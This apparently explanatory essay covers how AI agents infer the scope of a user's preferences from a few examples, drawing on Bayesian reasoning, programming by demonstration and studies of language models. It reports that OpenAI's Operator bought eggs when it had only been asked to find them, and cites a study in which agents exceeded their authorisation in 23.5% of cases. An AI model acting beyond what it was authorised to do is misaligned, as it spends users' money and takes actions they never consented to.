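# How far an agent should extrapolate a user's preferences from a handful of examples

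## What is an agent doing when it extrapolates a preference?

An AI agent seldom has a full account of what its user wants. It must infer what the user would want in a new case from a few past choices, an edit, and perhaps one complaint. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, first in software that learned office tasks by watching someone do them, and now in assistants that run on large language models. How far an agent should extrapolate from so little evidence depends partly on statistics and partly on what people mean when they choose or correct something in front of the agent.

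A booking agent has seen a traveller choose an aisle seat on three work trips. She now asks it to book a holiday flight and does not mention seats. It can book an aisle seat, book without regard to seat, or ask her.

Lawyers call the person an agent acts for the *principal*. Here the principal also types the requests, so we can call her "the user". An *example* is any single piece of evidence about what she wants, such as each of her three choices. Those choices are *demonstrations*, because she made them herself and the agent only observed. If the agent had booked her a window seat and she had changed it, her change would have been a *correction*, which is also an example. To *extrapolate* is to apply a preference inferred from examples to a case that differs from them, as the agent does if it books the aisle seat for the holiday.

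Whether that works depends on the *scope* of the preference, the set of situations in which it holds. She may have long legs and want the aisle on every flight. She may want it only when she has a meeting to get to, and prefer a window seat on holiday. Or her employer's booking site may list aisle seats first, and she may have no preference at all. All of these explanations fit the three choices equally well. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes this as a general obstacle to learning from behaviour, because many reward functions (numerical accounts of what someone is trying to achieve) would make the same behaviour optimal. Watching more work trips would not help much here. The agent needs a different kind of evidence, or some prior idea of what travellers tend to be like.

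Scope also has more dimensions than work and leisure. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists the tasks, tools and time windows that a preference may govern, and whether the preference is advisory or has become a default that the software executes. An agent that buys a ticket for an aisle seat extrapolates much further from the same evidence than one that only lists aisle seats first.

*Over-extension* is applying a preference outside its scope, and *under-extension* is failing to apply it inside its scope. If the traveller wanted the window and the agent books the aisle, she has a worse flight, or she has to notice the mistake in time and perhaps pay to change it. If she did want the aisle and the agent didn't apply that preference, she has to tell it, and tell it again on the next trip. This repetition is easy to overlook because each instance is so small, but an assistant that has to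 be told everything twice doesn't save much work. Under-extension is also common. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested whether systems could recall a preference and then whether they acted on it. The best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered.

An agent doesn't know the scope of a preference, so it cannot avoid both errors every time, but it can hold the right amount of confidence. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is *calibrated* if it rains on about seventy of them. A single dry day is not enough to tell whether the forecaster is calibrated.

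The same test works for preferences when applied across many users. Suppose the agent gives a 70% probability that this traveller's aisle preference carries over to her holiday. She either wants the aisle or does not, so her case alone cannot show whether 70% was right. But if about 70% of all users who gave the same three examples want the aisle on holiday, the agent's extrapolation is calibrated.

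The choice of group matters because, among all travellers, an agent could look perfectly calibrated by ignoring the examples and quoting the share of people who like aisle seats. Counting only the people who gave the same evidence prevents this. But agents usually know other things too. If this traveller is flying with a toddler, the group shrinks to people with the same three choices and a toddler, and a few more details would leave nobody to count, so in practice someone has to decide which details to set aside. Still, the standard is the right one for the concern raised in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, about systems that are overconfident on weak evidence when a preference learned in one context only partly transfers to another.

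### Wanting, authorising and benefiting

Suppose the agent is sure, and correct, that the traveller wants an aisle seat on her holiday, and the seat costs $40 extra. That doesn't establish that the agent may spend the money, because she can want the seat without having authorised the agent to buy it.

The law has long distinguished between what a principal has authorized and what she would like. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has indicated, including implied authority to do whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. Their example is sending a document by overnight mail. If the principal names no courier, the agent may pick one. If the principal says to spend up to $100 and have it there by 10 a.m., an agent who pays UPS $95 when the Postal Service charges $75 has probably acted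 within its authority, because the mail has had recent problems. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority, and a human agent might have to cover the extra $50. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) says the test is whether the agent reasonably believed that the principal had consented, and it isn't enough that she would have liked the result.

These analogies apply well enough to software, although *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that software cannot legally be an agent under common law. Good evidence of what a user wants makes it more reasonable to infer her consent to small things, so wanting and authorising overlap in easy cases. When an action involves money, other people or irreversible steps, she can want the result without having authorised the agent to act.

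In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to his column, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen for $13.19 on another site, for a total of $31.43 with the tip and fees. The purchase did not satisfy Fowler's preference for cheap eggs, but even a perfect guess about which eggs he wanted would not have justified it, because he had only asked Operator to find them. OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation and had fallen short of its safeguards. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents in its tests still exceeded their authorisation in 23.5% of cases under ordinary, non-malicious pressure.

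Learning the user's preferences about permission as well would only partly fix this. When participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) wrote standing rules for an agent, they chose "ask" for most of them. People may want to decide case by case, and someone whose taste in seats is entirely predictable can still want to confirm the choice herself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, accordingly recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

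What is good for the user can also differ from what she prefers. Gabriel distinguishes an agent that does what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers from one that does what is in her interest. He points out that the two can diverge systematically, because people choose badly when they lack information, have addictions, and learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the more everyday example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice. Our traveller may like the aisle and sleep worse there. An agent that moved her to the window to help her sleep might be right about the sleep, but it would no longer be estimating her preference, and it could not learn from any number of past seat choices whether she would accept being overruled.

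Extrapolation is a problem about wanting. Authority comes into it whenever the agent goes on to act on its estimate.

### From macros to Turvy

Software developers faced this problem long before language models, in a field called programming by demonstration or programming by example. The field aimed to let people who could not program automate repetitive work. The user would perform a task once or twice, and the software would write a program to do the rest. David Canfield Smith's Pygmalion, published in 1977, was an early landmark.

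The commercial alternative was the macro recorder, which replays keystrokes and clicks. Cypher (1991) illustrates its limits in *Eager*. A user selects "William" in "Dear William", then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A macro cannot go on to select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter because it cannot form the rule "everything after Dear". This is a pure case of under-extension. Cypher also describes the opposite failure, in which a user expects the software to delete every document in one folder but it deletes every document on the disk. Both programs would have matched what the user had done so far.

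Eager, the system Cypher built at Apple, detected repetition and highlighted in green its prediction of the user's next selection. It never asked questions; users implicitly rejected a prediction by doing something else. When seven people tried it without instructions, it detected the pattern in every task they carried out correctly, but it sometimes offered help too early, on meaningless patterns. Cypher then guarded against bad inferences by requiring two full repetitions, or three for very simple patterns. All seven were also uncomfortable when Eager took over. Cypher addressed this separate problem of control by adding a backup copy and a mode that paused before each step.

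Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) used the name *instructible agent* for software that learns by watching a user work on concrete examples, listening to comments and asking questions. They described the "central problem" as inferring what the user wants from these actions. In the best-known study of this problem, a researcher sat behind a screen and played an agent called Turvy, following rules that limited what Turvy could notice, understand and infer. The users knew that a person was playing Turvy, but they soon spoke to it curtly and called it "it".

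In one task the user taught Turvy to put a heading such as "[Agre 88]" above each of 18 bibliography entries. Turvy had no built-in knowledge of names, dates or bibliographies. Maulsby's *The Turvy Experience* describes how it generalised from a single example. Turvy began with the simplest description of what the user had selected, "a word", and checked whether a search for that description would have found the same text. The search would have stopped at "Philip" in "Philip E. Agre:", so Turvy added features of the surrounding text until the description picked out "Agre" as a word followed by a colon and then italics. With later examples, Turvy loosened the description when it missed something and tightened it when it matched too much. If neither change fitted every example so far, Turvy started a new special case. It asked the user to confirm each change.

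After the user typed "88" in the first heading, Turvy mistakenly offered to type "88" in the next one. It had copied the digits instead of taking them from the end of the date. For the author Kurt van Lehn, it picked "Lehn", and the user corrected this to "van Lehn". When Turvy asked what was different about this case, the user said "Hmm". Turvy then suggested a feature of the word "van" that it might look for, and the user hesitantly answered "In this case, yes", which didn't establish whether the same rule should apply to the next entry.

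Turvy did nearly all the editing on 14 of the 18 entries, with the other four serving as examples, and made four mistakes on average. By hand, the job would have taken more than 110 mouse clicks and 90 menu commands. Maulsby and Witten (1997), in *Teaching Agents to Learn*, concluded that users were content to teach special cases as they came up and did not need to foresee them. They also found that proposing a guess got better answers than asking "What's relevant here?" Every user who worked with Turvy said they would use a real version, but they thought it foolhardy to leave it unsupervised. One person refused to work with it because he was convinced he would have to anticipate every exception. The formal study had only seven or eight participants (the published accounts differ), so the numbers are rough. Maulsby and Witten later built a real learning system, Cima, which performed at about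 the level of the hidden researcher on transcripts of the sessions.

### What has changed since

Turvy had trouble with "88" because it started with almost no knowledge of the world. A current language model can recognise a year. Riedl and Desai point out that these models have learned from large amounts of text about everyday tasks, including travel itineraries, so a model has strong expectations about what people want from a flight before it sees any of the traveller's choices. Cypher now writes on a personal web page that with language models "my dream of End User Programming has come true."

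Much of an agent's success in extrapolating a preference comes from its expectations about people in general. In *DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, 18 people judged actions that a model proposed for their queries. Some proposals were generic, and others drew on the person's own past choices. The personal history helped only modestly. The study covered one kind of task and one model, GPT-4.1, which is now old, but it suggests that a sensible guess about people in general is hard to beat. Such a guess serves people with unusual preferences worst. If most people want a window seat on holiday, a model that relies on that fact will serve most travellers well, but when someone wants the aisle everywhere, it will keep applying that preference too narrowly.

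The other change is that the agent now acts on its guess. Eager and Turvy worked inside one document or one stack of cards while the user watched and could stop them, for example by shouting "Stop" when Turvy reached for the wrong name. *Governing AI Agents* describes an agent that arranges a whole overseas holiday. It picks a destination to suit the person's tastes and budget, books the flights and accommodation, and sorts out the visa. Nobody would specify all of that in advance, so an agent that inferred nothing would be useless for the task. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 coding sessions and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. So agents have to fill gaps, and they now do it while the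 user is elsewhere. Fowler, for example, had walked away from the computer and learned about the eggs from a credit card alert.

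## How widely do a few examples justify generalising?

An agent that has seen a user choose three aisle seats needs more than those examples to decide on the next booking while the user is away. Gabriel's point that many reward functions fit the same behaviour goes back at least to 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour.

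Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward in a function doesn't change the person's ranking of her options or the right booking. Some of the other ambiguity goes away with more observation, because a person who always chooses well reveals her ranking to anyone who watches her in enough different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse kind that arises when people make mistakes.

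Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. So the traveller may like the aisle and book what she likes, hate the aisle and always book what she hates, or not care and book the aisle out of habit. All three accounts predict the same future bookings. The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

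Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an agent can't rule out the second account, absurd as it seems, by preferring simpler explanations. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
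2. Some silly pairs are almost exactly that simple. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
3. Take the sensible pair, whatever it is, and reverse the sign of every reward. Then alter the planner so that it reverses them back. The behaviour is identical, and the program is longer by about two minus signs.
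4. The sensible pair is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to record how people err. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would include facts like that.

The fourth step is a qualitative argument, which the paper labels a conjecture. The whole result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer had the shortest description. But the sign reversal in the third step needs very few assumptions, and it is the most worrying part, because an agent that got the sign wrong would work to give the traveller what she least wants.

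Their poker example shows that a reversed reward need not involve a perverse planner. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under both.

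To solve this problem, an agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want, or how they tend to err, that no amount of observation could provide. People must share many of these already, because they often agree about who is being irrational. The usual choice in machine learning is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that a person picks better options more often and makes her mistakes at random. This rules out the possibility that the traveller always books what she hates, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. If her employer's site lists aisle seats first and she clicks on the top option three times, an agent that assumes random error will count each click as new evidence that she likes the aisle. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, but a wrong model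 of the person can lead an agent to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

For seats, it seems safe enough to assume that the traveller mostly picks what she wants. An agent that only repeated her choices wouldn't need that assumption, because all the rival accounts give the same prediction of what she will book. The assumption matters more when the agent starts choosing among hundreds of flights that she would never have looked at.

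### Weighing the explanations

With that assumption in place, the agent still has to work out the scope of the preference, and for this there is a definite procedure. The agent lists its *hypotheses*, which here are candidate scopes: every trip, work trips only, flights under three hours. It gives each a *prior*, which is its probability before the agent has seen any examples. Then it works out the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these particular examples if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

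P(h | examples) = P(examples | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The result is the *posterior*. To predict a new case, the agent averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. If "every trip" has a probability of 60% and the agent used only that hypothesis because it was the most likely, it would be certain that the user wants an aisle seat on holiday.

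The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) traces the standard treatment to Roger Shepard, who studied how people and animals generalise from a single example in 1987. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his account to several examples in 2001. Their extension assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the cases the true hypothesis covers. If a hypothesis covers |h| cases, each example then has probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. A hypothesis that excludes any example has a likelihood of zero.

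Under the *size principle*, narrower hypotheses that fit the examples become more probable relative to broader ones with each new example. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) gives the example of a hidden set of numbers that contains 2 and 8. Both numbers are even and both are powers of two. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 upwards, so the likelihoods are 1/2,500 and 1/36, a ratio of about 69 to 1 in favour of powers of two. It would be quite a coincidence for two random even numbers both to be powers of two.

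### Where the examples came from

The size principle holds under *strong sampling*, in which the examples come from the cases where the preference holds. Under *weak sampling*, cases come up independently of the preference, and the agent sees what the user does in each. How the examples were sampled can matter more than how many there are.

Suppose the traveller takes ten work trips and ten holiday trips a year, and the agent considers two hypotheses. The first, with a prior of 0.75, is that she wants an aisle seat on every trip. The second, with a prior of 0.25, is that she wants one on work trips but has no pattern on holidays, when she wants one about half the time. The agent has seen three examples, all from work trips.

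Suppose first that she keeps a folder of trips on which she cared about having the aisle, and the agent opened three of them at random. If she cares on every trip, half the folder is holidays, and the chance of drawing three work trips is about 1 in 8. If she cares only on work trips, that chance is 1. The likelihoods are therefore in the ratio 1 to 8. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.75 against 2, so the probability of "every trip" falls to 0.75/2.75, or 0.27. The chance that she wants an aisle on her holiday is then 0.27 plus half of the remaining 0.73, or 0.64.

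Now suppose there is no folder. The agent started work in March, and the next three trips on her calendar happened to be for work. Both hypotheses predict an aisle seat on a work trip, so seeing one doesn't help the agent tell which is true. The probability of "every trip" stays at 0.75, and the chance of an aisle seat on holiday stays at 0.75 plus half of 0.25, or 0.875.

| Work-trip examples | "Every trip", strong sampling | Aisle on holiday, strong sampling | Aisle on holiday, weak sampling |
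|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.875 |

It may seem odd that more aisle seats should make the agent less confident about the next aisle seat. But under strong sampling, every example that could have been a holiday and wasn't is a small piece of evidence about holidays. In this case the aisle never becomes the worse guess, because the narrow hypothesis has her choosing at random on holiday. If it had her wanting the window instead, three examples would leave only a 0.27 chance of the aisle, and the agent's best guess would flip. (Whether 0.64 is enough to book without asking depends on the cost of a mistake.)

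Under weak sampling, the agent would learn nothing about holidays from a hundred more work trips, but it would learn something from a single holiday. If she took an aisle seat on that holiday, the probability of "every trip" would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. If she took a window seat, the agent would rule out "every trip", or consider it very unlikely if it allows for slips.

Real records often fall in between. Suppose the agent's memory adds a note only when she picks an aisle seat. If she wants the aisle on every trip, half of the notes will come from work trips. If she wants it only for work, two-thirds will, because she still ends up in an aisle seat on about five of her ten holidays. Three notes that all come from work trips then favour "work only" by about 2.4 to 1, which puts the probability of "every trip" at 0.56 and of an aisle seat on holiday at 0.78. So the same three bookings can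 give a probability of 0.64, 0.78 or 0.875 for an aisle seat on holiday, depending on how they got into the agent's memory, and an agent that keeps only the bookings can't tell which is right. A user who deliberately picks revealing examples is a different case, because her choice of examples is also evidence.

Linguists have argued for decades about a similar problem, which is how children learn to speak largely from hearing correct sentences, with little instruction about which sentences are wrong. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how the sentences a child hears are sampled. If a child is only trying to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, learning from correct examples alone looks close to impossible. But if she assumes that what she hears is a sample of how people speak, then a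 construction that never turns up is probably not allowed, and a long enough typical sample can identify the language. Like parents, users mostly show what they want and seldom list what they don't, but the agent's three bookings are a very short sample.

### What people do

Much of the evidence on human generalisation comes from the *number game*, which Tenenbaum introduced in the 1990s. A player sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. Bazigaran and Sohn compared a Bayesian model with a public dataset of people's answers to 255 sets of examples. People generalised readily from a single number. Shown 15, they tended to accept numbers near 15 and multiples of five, as the model did. When they saw two numbers close together, such as 10 and 3, they became gradually less likely to accept numbers farther away. When the two were far apart, such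 as 70 and 15, they leaned towards a rule that covered both.

Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. They scored each version by how far its answers diverged from people's, from 0 (identical) to 1. The full model scored 0.36. A version that used only the most likely hypothesis scored much worse, at 0.60. A version without the size principle, which checked only whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, scored 0.33, slightly better than the full model. These results are good evidence that people average over hypotheses, but they don't support the size principle.

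Peterson and Griffiths found more support for the size principle with a different method. They used people's ratings of how similar two things are, such as a zebra and a lion, along with lists of each thing's features. If the size principle holds, sharing a rare feature should make two things seem more alike than sharing a common one. Across 15 categories, from birds to kitchen utensils, the correlation between how many things had a feature and how much that feature counted towards similarity averaged −0.43. It was −0.42 across five sets of photographs. A further 17 datasets averaged −0.63, but some of those correlations rest on as few as two features. The correlations were consistently negative, but their strength varied a lot for no obvious reason.

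People may favour narrow categories without thinking about sampling. Peterson and Griffiths cite a 2010 derivation by Navarro and Perfors in which the same relationship appears if people prefer features whose members resemble one another. The correlations therefore don't show that people would treat the folder and the calendar differently, which an agent has to do.

People also depart from Bayes' rule when examples arrive one at a time. The rule multiplies likelihoods, so the order of the examples should make no difference, but it made a large difference in an experiment modelled by Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first settled on "numbers around 30" and kept that idea when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came second from last, people settled on multiples of three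 and disregarded the 31. They were more likely to stick with a first idea if they had to memorise other numbers at the same time. The paper reproduces these effects with a model that can keep only a limited number of hypotheses at once, and so may have discarded the right one before the evidence for it arrives.

### What language models do

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI model. It barely generalised from a single example. When shown 15, for instance, it accepted little else. With four examples, it matched the Bayesian model about as well as people did. The version of the Bayesian model that best described its answers left out the priors and chose whichever hypothesis made the examples most likely. This explains why it generalised so little from 15, because the hypothesis that makes 15 most likely is the set that contains only 15. An assistant that reasoned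 this way about preferences would generalise far too little from one example.

But o1-mini is now a very old model. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released up to April 2026, and one trial of the number game shows nearly the opposite behaviour. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought that 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it in all ten runs, on the ground that all the numbers were odd. The size principle supports the people's answer, because there are 50 odd numbers up to 100 and only 25 whole numbers from 15 to 39, so three examples favour the narrower set by 8 to 1. Only a strong prior for "odd numbers" would justify the models' certainty. This is weak evidence about models in general, since Wu and colleagues picked the trial for its stark disagreement and only 11 people had answered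 it.

The researchers found more broadly that repeated answers from a model vary less than answers from different people. Claude Opus showed about 10% of the human variability and GPT-5.2 about 72%. When the researchers instead asked a model to state how people's answers would be distributed, it came much closer to the human distribution. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median divergence from people fell from 0.29 to 0.11. A model can therefore give the same answer ten times in a row and still describe the alternatives, so running an agent repeatedly is a poor way to find out how sure it should be.

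The most direct test with preferences is the flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). Each simulated user has fixed preferences about four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. She may like or dislike each feature, strongly or weakly, or be indifferent to it. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one she chose. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. The study used 624 simulated users and compared language models with an exact Bayesian assistant, which starts with every possible user equally likely and rules out those whose preferences don't match the choices. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

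| Assistant | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People (48 of the simulated users) | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

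The bottom row is a useful benchmark for what a few examples can justify. An assistant that makes perfect use of one choice is still wrong about 42% of the time, and after five choices about 19% of the time. The untrained language models did much worse, and most learned little after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step or extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help. All of these models are old now, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do.

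Training helped a great deal. Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of each of three models. One learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose, and the other learned from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Surprisingly, the second version did better for all three models. A likely reason is that the correct answer in round one depends on facts about the user that nobody could know yet, so a model trained on it learns to guess beyond the evidence. The Bayesian assistant's recommendations reflect the evidence so far, even when they are wrong. The gains also carried over to tasks outside the training, such as shopping for real products, where Gemma scored 54% without training, 61% after training on correct answers about flights, and 73% after training on Bayesian guesses about flights.

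A model could imitate those guesses without representing the user's preferences. To test this, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. On new conversations, the model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact Bayesian choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the order of the earlier choices made no significant difference to either model. That is encouraging because language models are usually sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, according to *Everything Is Prediction*, an overview of machine learning as Bayesian inference.

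Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences out of the internal states of both the model trained on Bayesian guesses and the one trained on correct answers. They then overwrote part of those states with a pattern for a different preference, such as a liking for high prices, and tested whether each model changed its recommendation when it should have and kept it otherwise. On a balanced score where chance is 50%, the Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the other 52%. They also fed each model's internal estimates into an exact calculation of the best flight, which raised agreement with the Bayesian choice by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained model and 9 for the other. So the Bayesian-trained model makes nearly full use of its estimates, and its remaining errors come mostly from the estimates themselves.

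The flight task leaves out much of the traveller's problem. A simulated user's preferences apply to every flight she takes, so an assistant must learn how much she cares about price but not *when* she cares about it. She also chooses among whatever flights come up, which is weak sampling. A model could score perfectly and still generalise badly from a folder of work trips.

### Missing hypotheses and borrowed priors

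Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses on the agent's list. Suppose the traveller really wants the aisle on short flights and the window on overnight ones, where she hopes to sleep, and all three of her work trips were short. Both hypotheses in the worked example imply an aisle seat on every work trip, so the agent would be certain, even before seeing any examples, that she wants one on an overnight work flight to Singapore. More short work trips wouldn't help, and the agent might not suspect that a hypothesis was missing until she complained about the Singapore flight.

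Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, point out that Bayesian accounts usually don't explain where the list of hypotheses comes from. In practice, the researcher writes it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid this by having a language model propose hypotheses in plain words and code, then weighing each by how well it fits the examples and how short its description is. They tested the method on 250 puzzles where the player must work out a rule for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals per example, it matched people's successes and failures better than an older program that searched up to 500,000 candidates. Something similar could work for preferences, since a language model can easily propose "aisle unless she wants to sleep". But any hypothesis the model doesn't propose still has a probability of zero.

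Lepori and colleagues also found evidence that language models may not go through a list at all. They gave small models four examples of a category, such as birds, prime numbers or positive personal qualities. They could predict much of the resulting change inside the model by averaging its representations of the four words, then applying one fixed adjustment that strengthened some features and weakened others. The same adjustment worked reasonably well even for categories left out when fitting it. The models therefore seem to apply a general weighting of which similarities usually matter. This is efficient for familiar categories, but it would serve a user less well if her choices shared a feature that seldom matters to other people, such as being close to the toilets.

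A related weakness is that the agent has to base its prior on other people's preferences. Qiu and colleagues also tested their assistants on 500 real participants choosing their own flights. The untrained models now did well from the start, apparently because most people want similar things, such as low fares, but they still did not improve as they saw more choices. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe this habit as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An agent can therefore score well on average by relying entirely on a stereotype.

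An agent whose estimates are calibrated across all its customers can still be wrong about particular groups of them. Suppose that the traveller's prior of 0.75 is an average over two equally large groups of customers, and that "every trip" is true for 95% of one group and 55% of the other. Under weak sampling, the agent gives everyone a 0.875 chance of wanting the aisle on holiday, which is right on average across all its customers. But the correct figure is 0.975 for the first group and 0.775 for the second. The agent could do better by working out which group the traveller belongs to, but it would then be guessing her wishes from the sort of person she appears to be.

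More evidence can correct a bad prior, but how quickly again depends on how the examples were sampled. In the folder case, each work-trip example halves the odds of "every trip", so a prior of 0.75 falls below even odds after two examples, and a prior of 0.99 after seven. In the calendar case, work-trip examples never correct the prior. This all assumes the agent updates on the examples. The untrained models in the flight study mostly didn't, so if a traveller who likes to pay for comfort picked the expensive flight four times in a row, the models would probably still recommend the cheap one the fifth time.

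## Should the agent assume the examples were chosen to teach it?

The agent could infer different things from the traveller's three work trips depending on whether it drew them at random from a folder or they were the next trips on her calendar. If she picked them herself to show the agent what she wants, it can also reason about the trips she left out. She would probably have included a holiday if she wanted the aisle on holiday as well, so its absence suggests that she wants the aisle only for work trips.

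People reason this way whenever they talk, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and brief, and they work out what she means partly from what she could have said instead. If a colleague says that some of the invoices are ready, listeners conclude that some aren't, because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call this *pragmatic* inference.

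In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned the idea into a probabilistic model called *Rational Speech Act*. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) lists its three parts as a literal listener, a pragmatic speaker and a pragmatic listener. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, explain these parts with three cartoon faces. One is bare, one wears glasses, and one wears glasses and a hat. The speaker has one face in mind and may say only "none", "glasses" or "hat".

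1. The literal listener considers only whether the word is true. "Glasses" is true of two faces, so each gets a probability of 1/2. "Hat" is true of one face, which gets a probability of 1.
2. The speaker chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it leads the literal listener to the right face. For the face with glasses and a hat, "hat" works every time and "glasses" half the time, so she says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. For the face with only glasses, she always says "glasses".
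3. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. On hearing "glasses", he compares a probability of 1 for the face with only glasses with 1/3 for the other, and gives the first a probability of 3/4.

In symbols, with w for what the speaker has in mind and u for what she says:

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The recursion could continue with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, but people probably stop about here because each further step takes more effort.

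The same steps work when the speaker chooses examples instead of words. Suppose the traveller goes through her folder of trips on which she cared about having the aisle, and chooses three to show the agent. If she cares only on work trips, she can only show work trips. If she cares on every trip, showing a holiday would tell a literal listener so for certain, while showing a work trip would leave him at even odds. In the model, a traveller who cares on every trip therefore chooses a work trip one time in three. The chance that she chooses three in a row is 1 in 27, compared with 1 in 8 for a random draw. With the same prior of 0.75, the probability of "every trip" falls to 0.10. The chance that she wants an aisle seat on holiday falls to 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the random draw and 0.875 for the calendar.

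An agent that assumes the user chose her examples to inform it is a *pragmatic reader* (or "pedagogic" in some papers). An agent that assumes she simply did what she wanted is a *literal reader*. The pragmatic reader learns more from each example if it is right about why she gave it. If the three trips were just the next ones on her calendar, 0.55 is much too low.

### Why a user might teach

Someone who knows that an agent is learning from her has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this, because it assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee, for example, would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is than to make a cup as fast as possible.

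"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, set by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot doesn't take on her tastes. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her some but doesn't start wanting coffee too. The human doesn't need to be told to teach, or the robot to learn, because both score higher when the robot knows more about that function.

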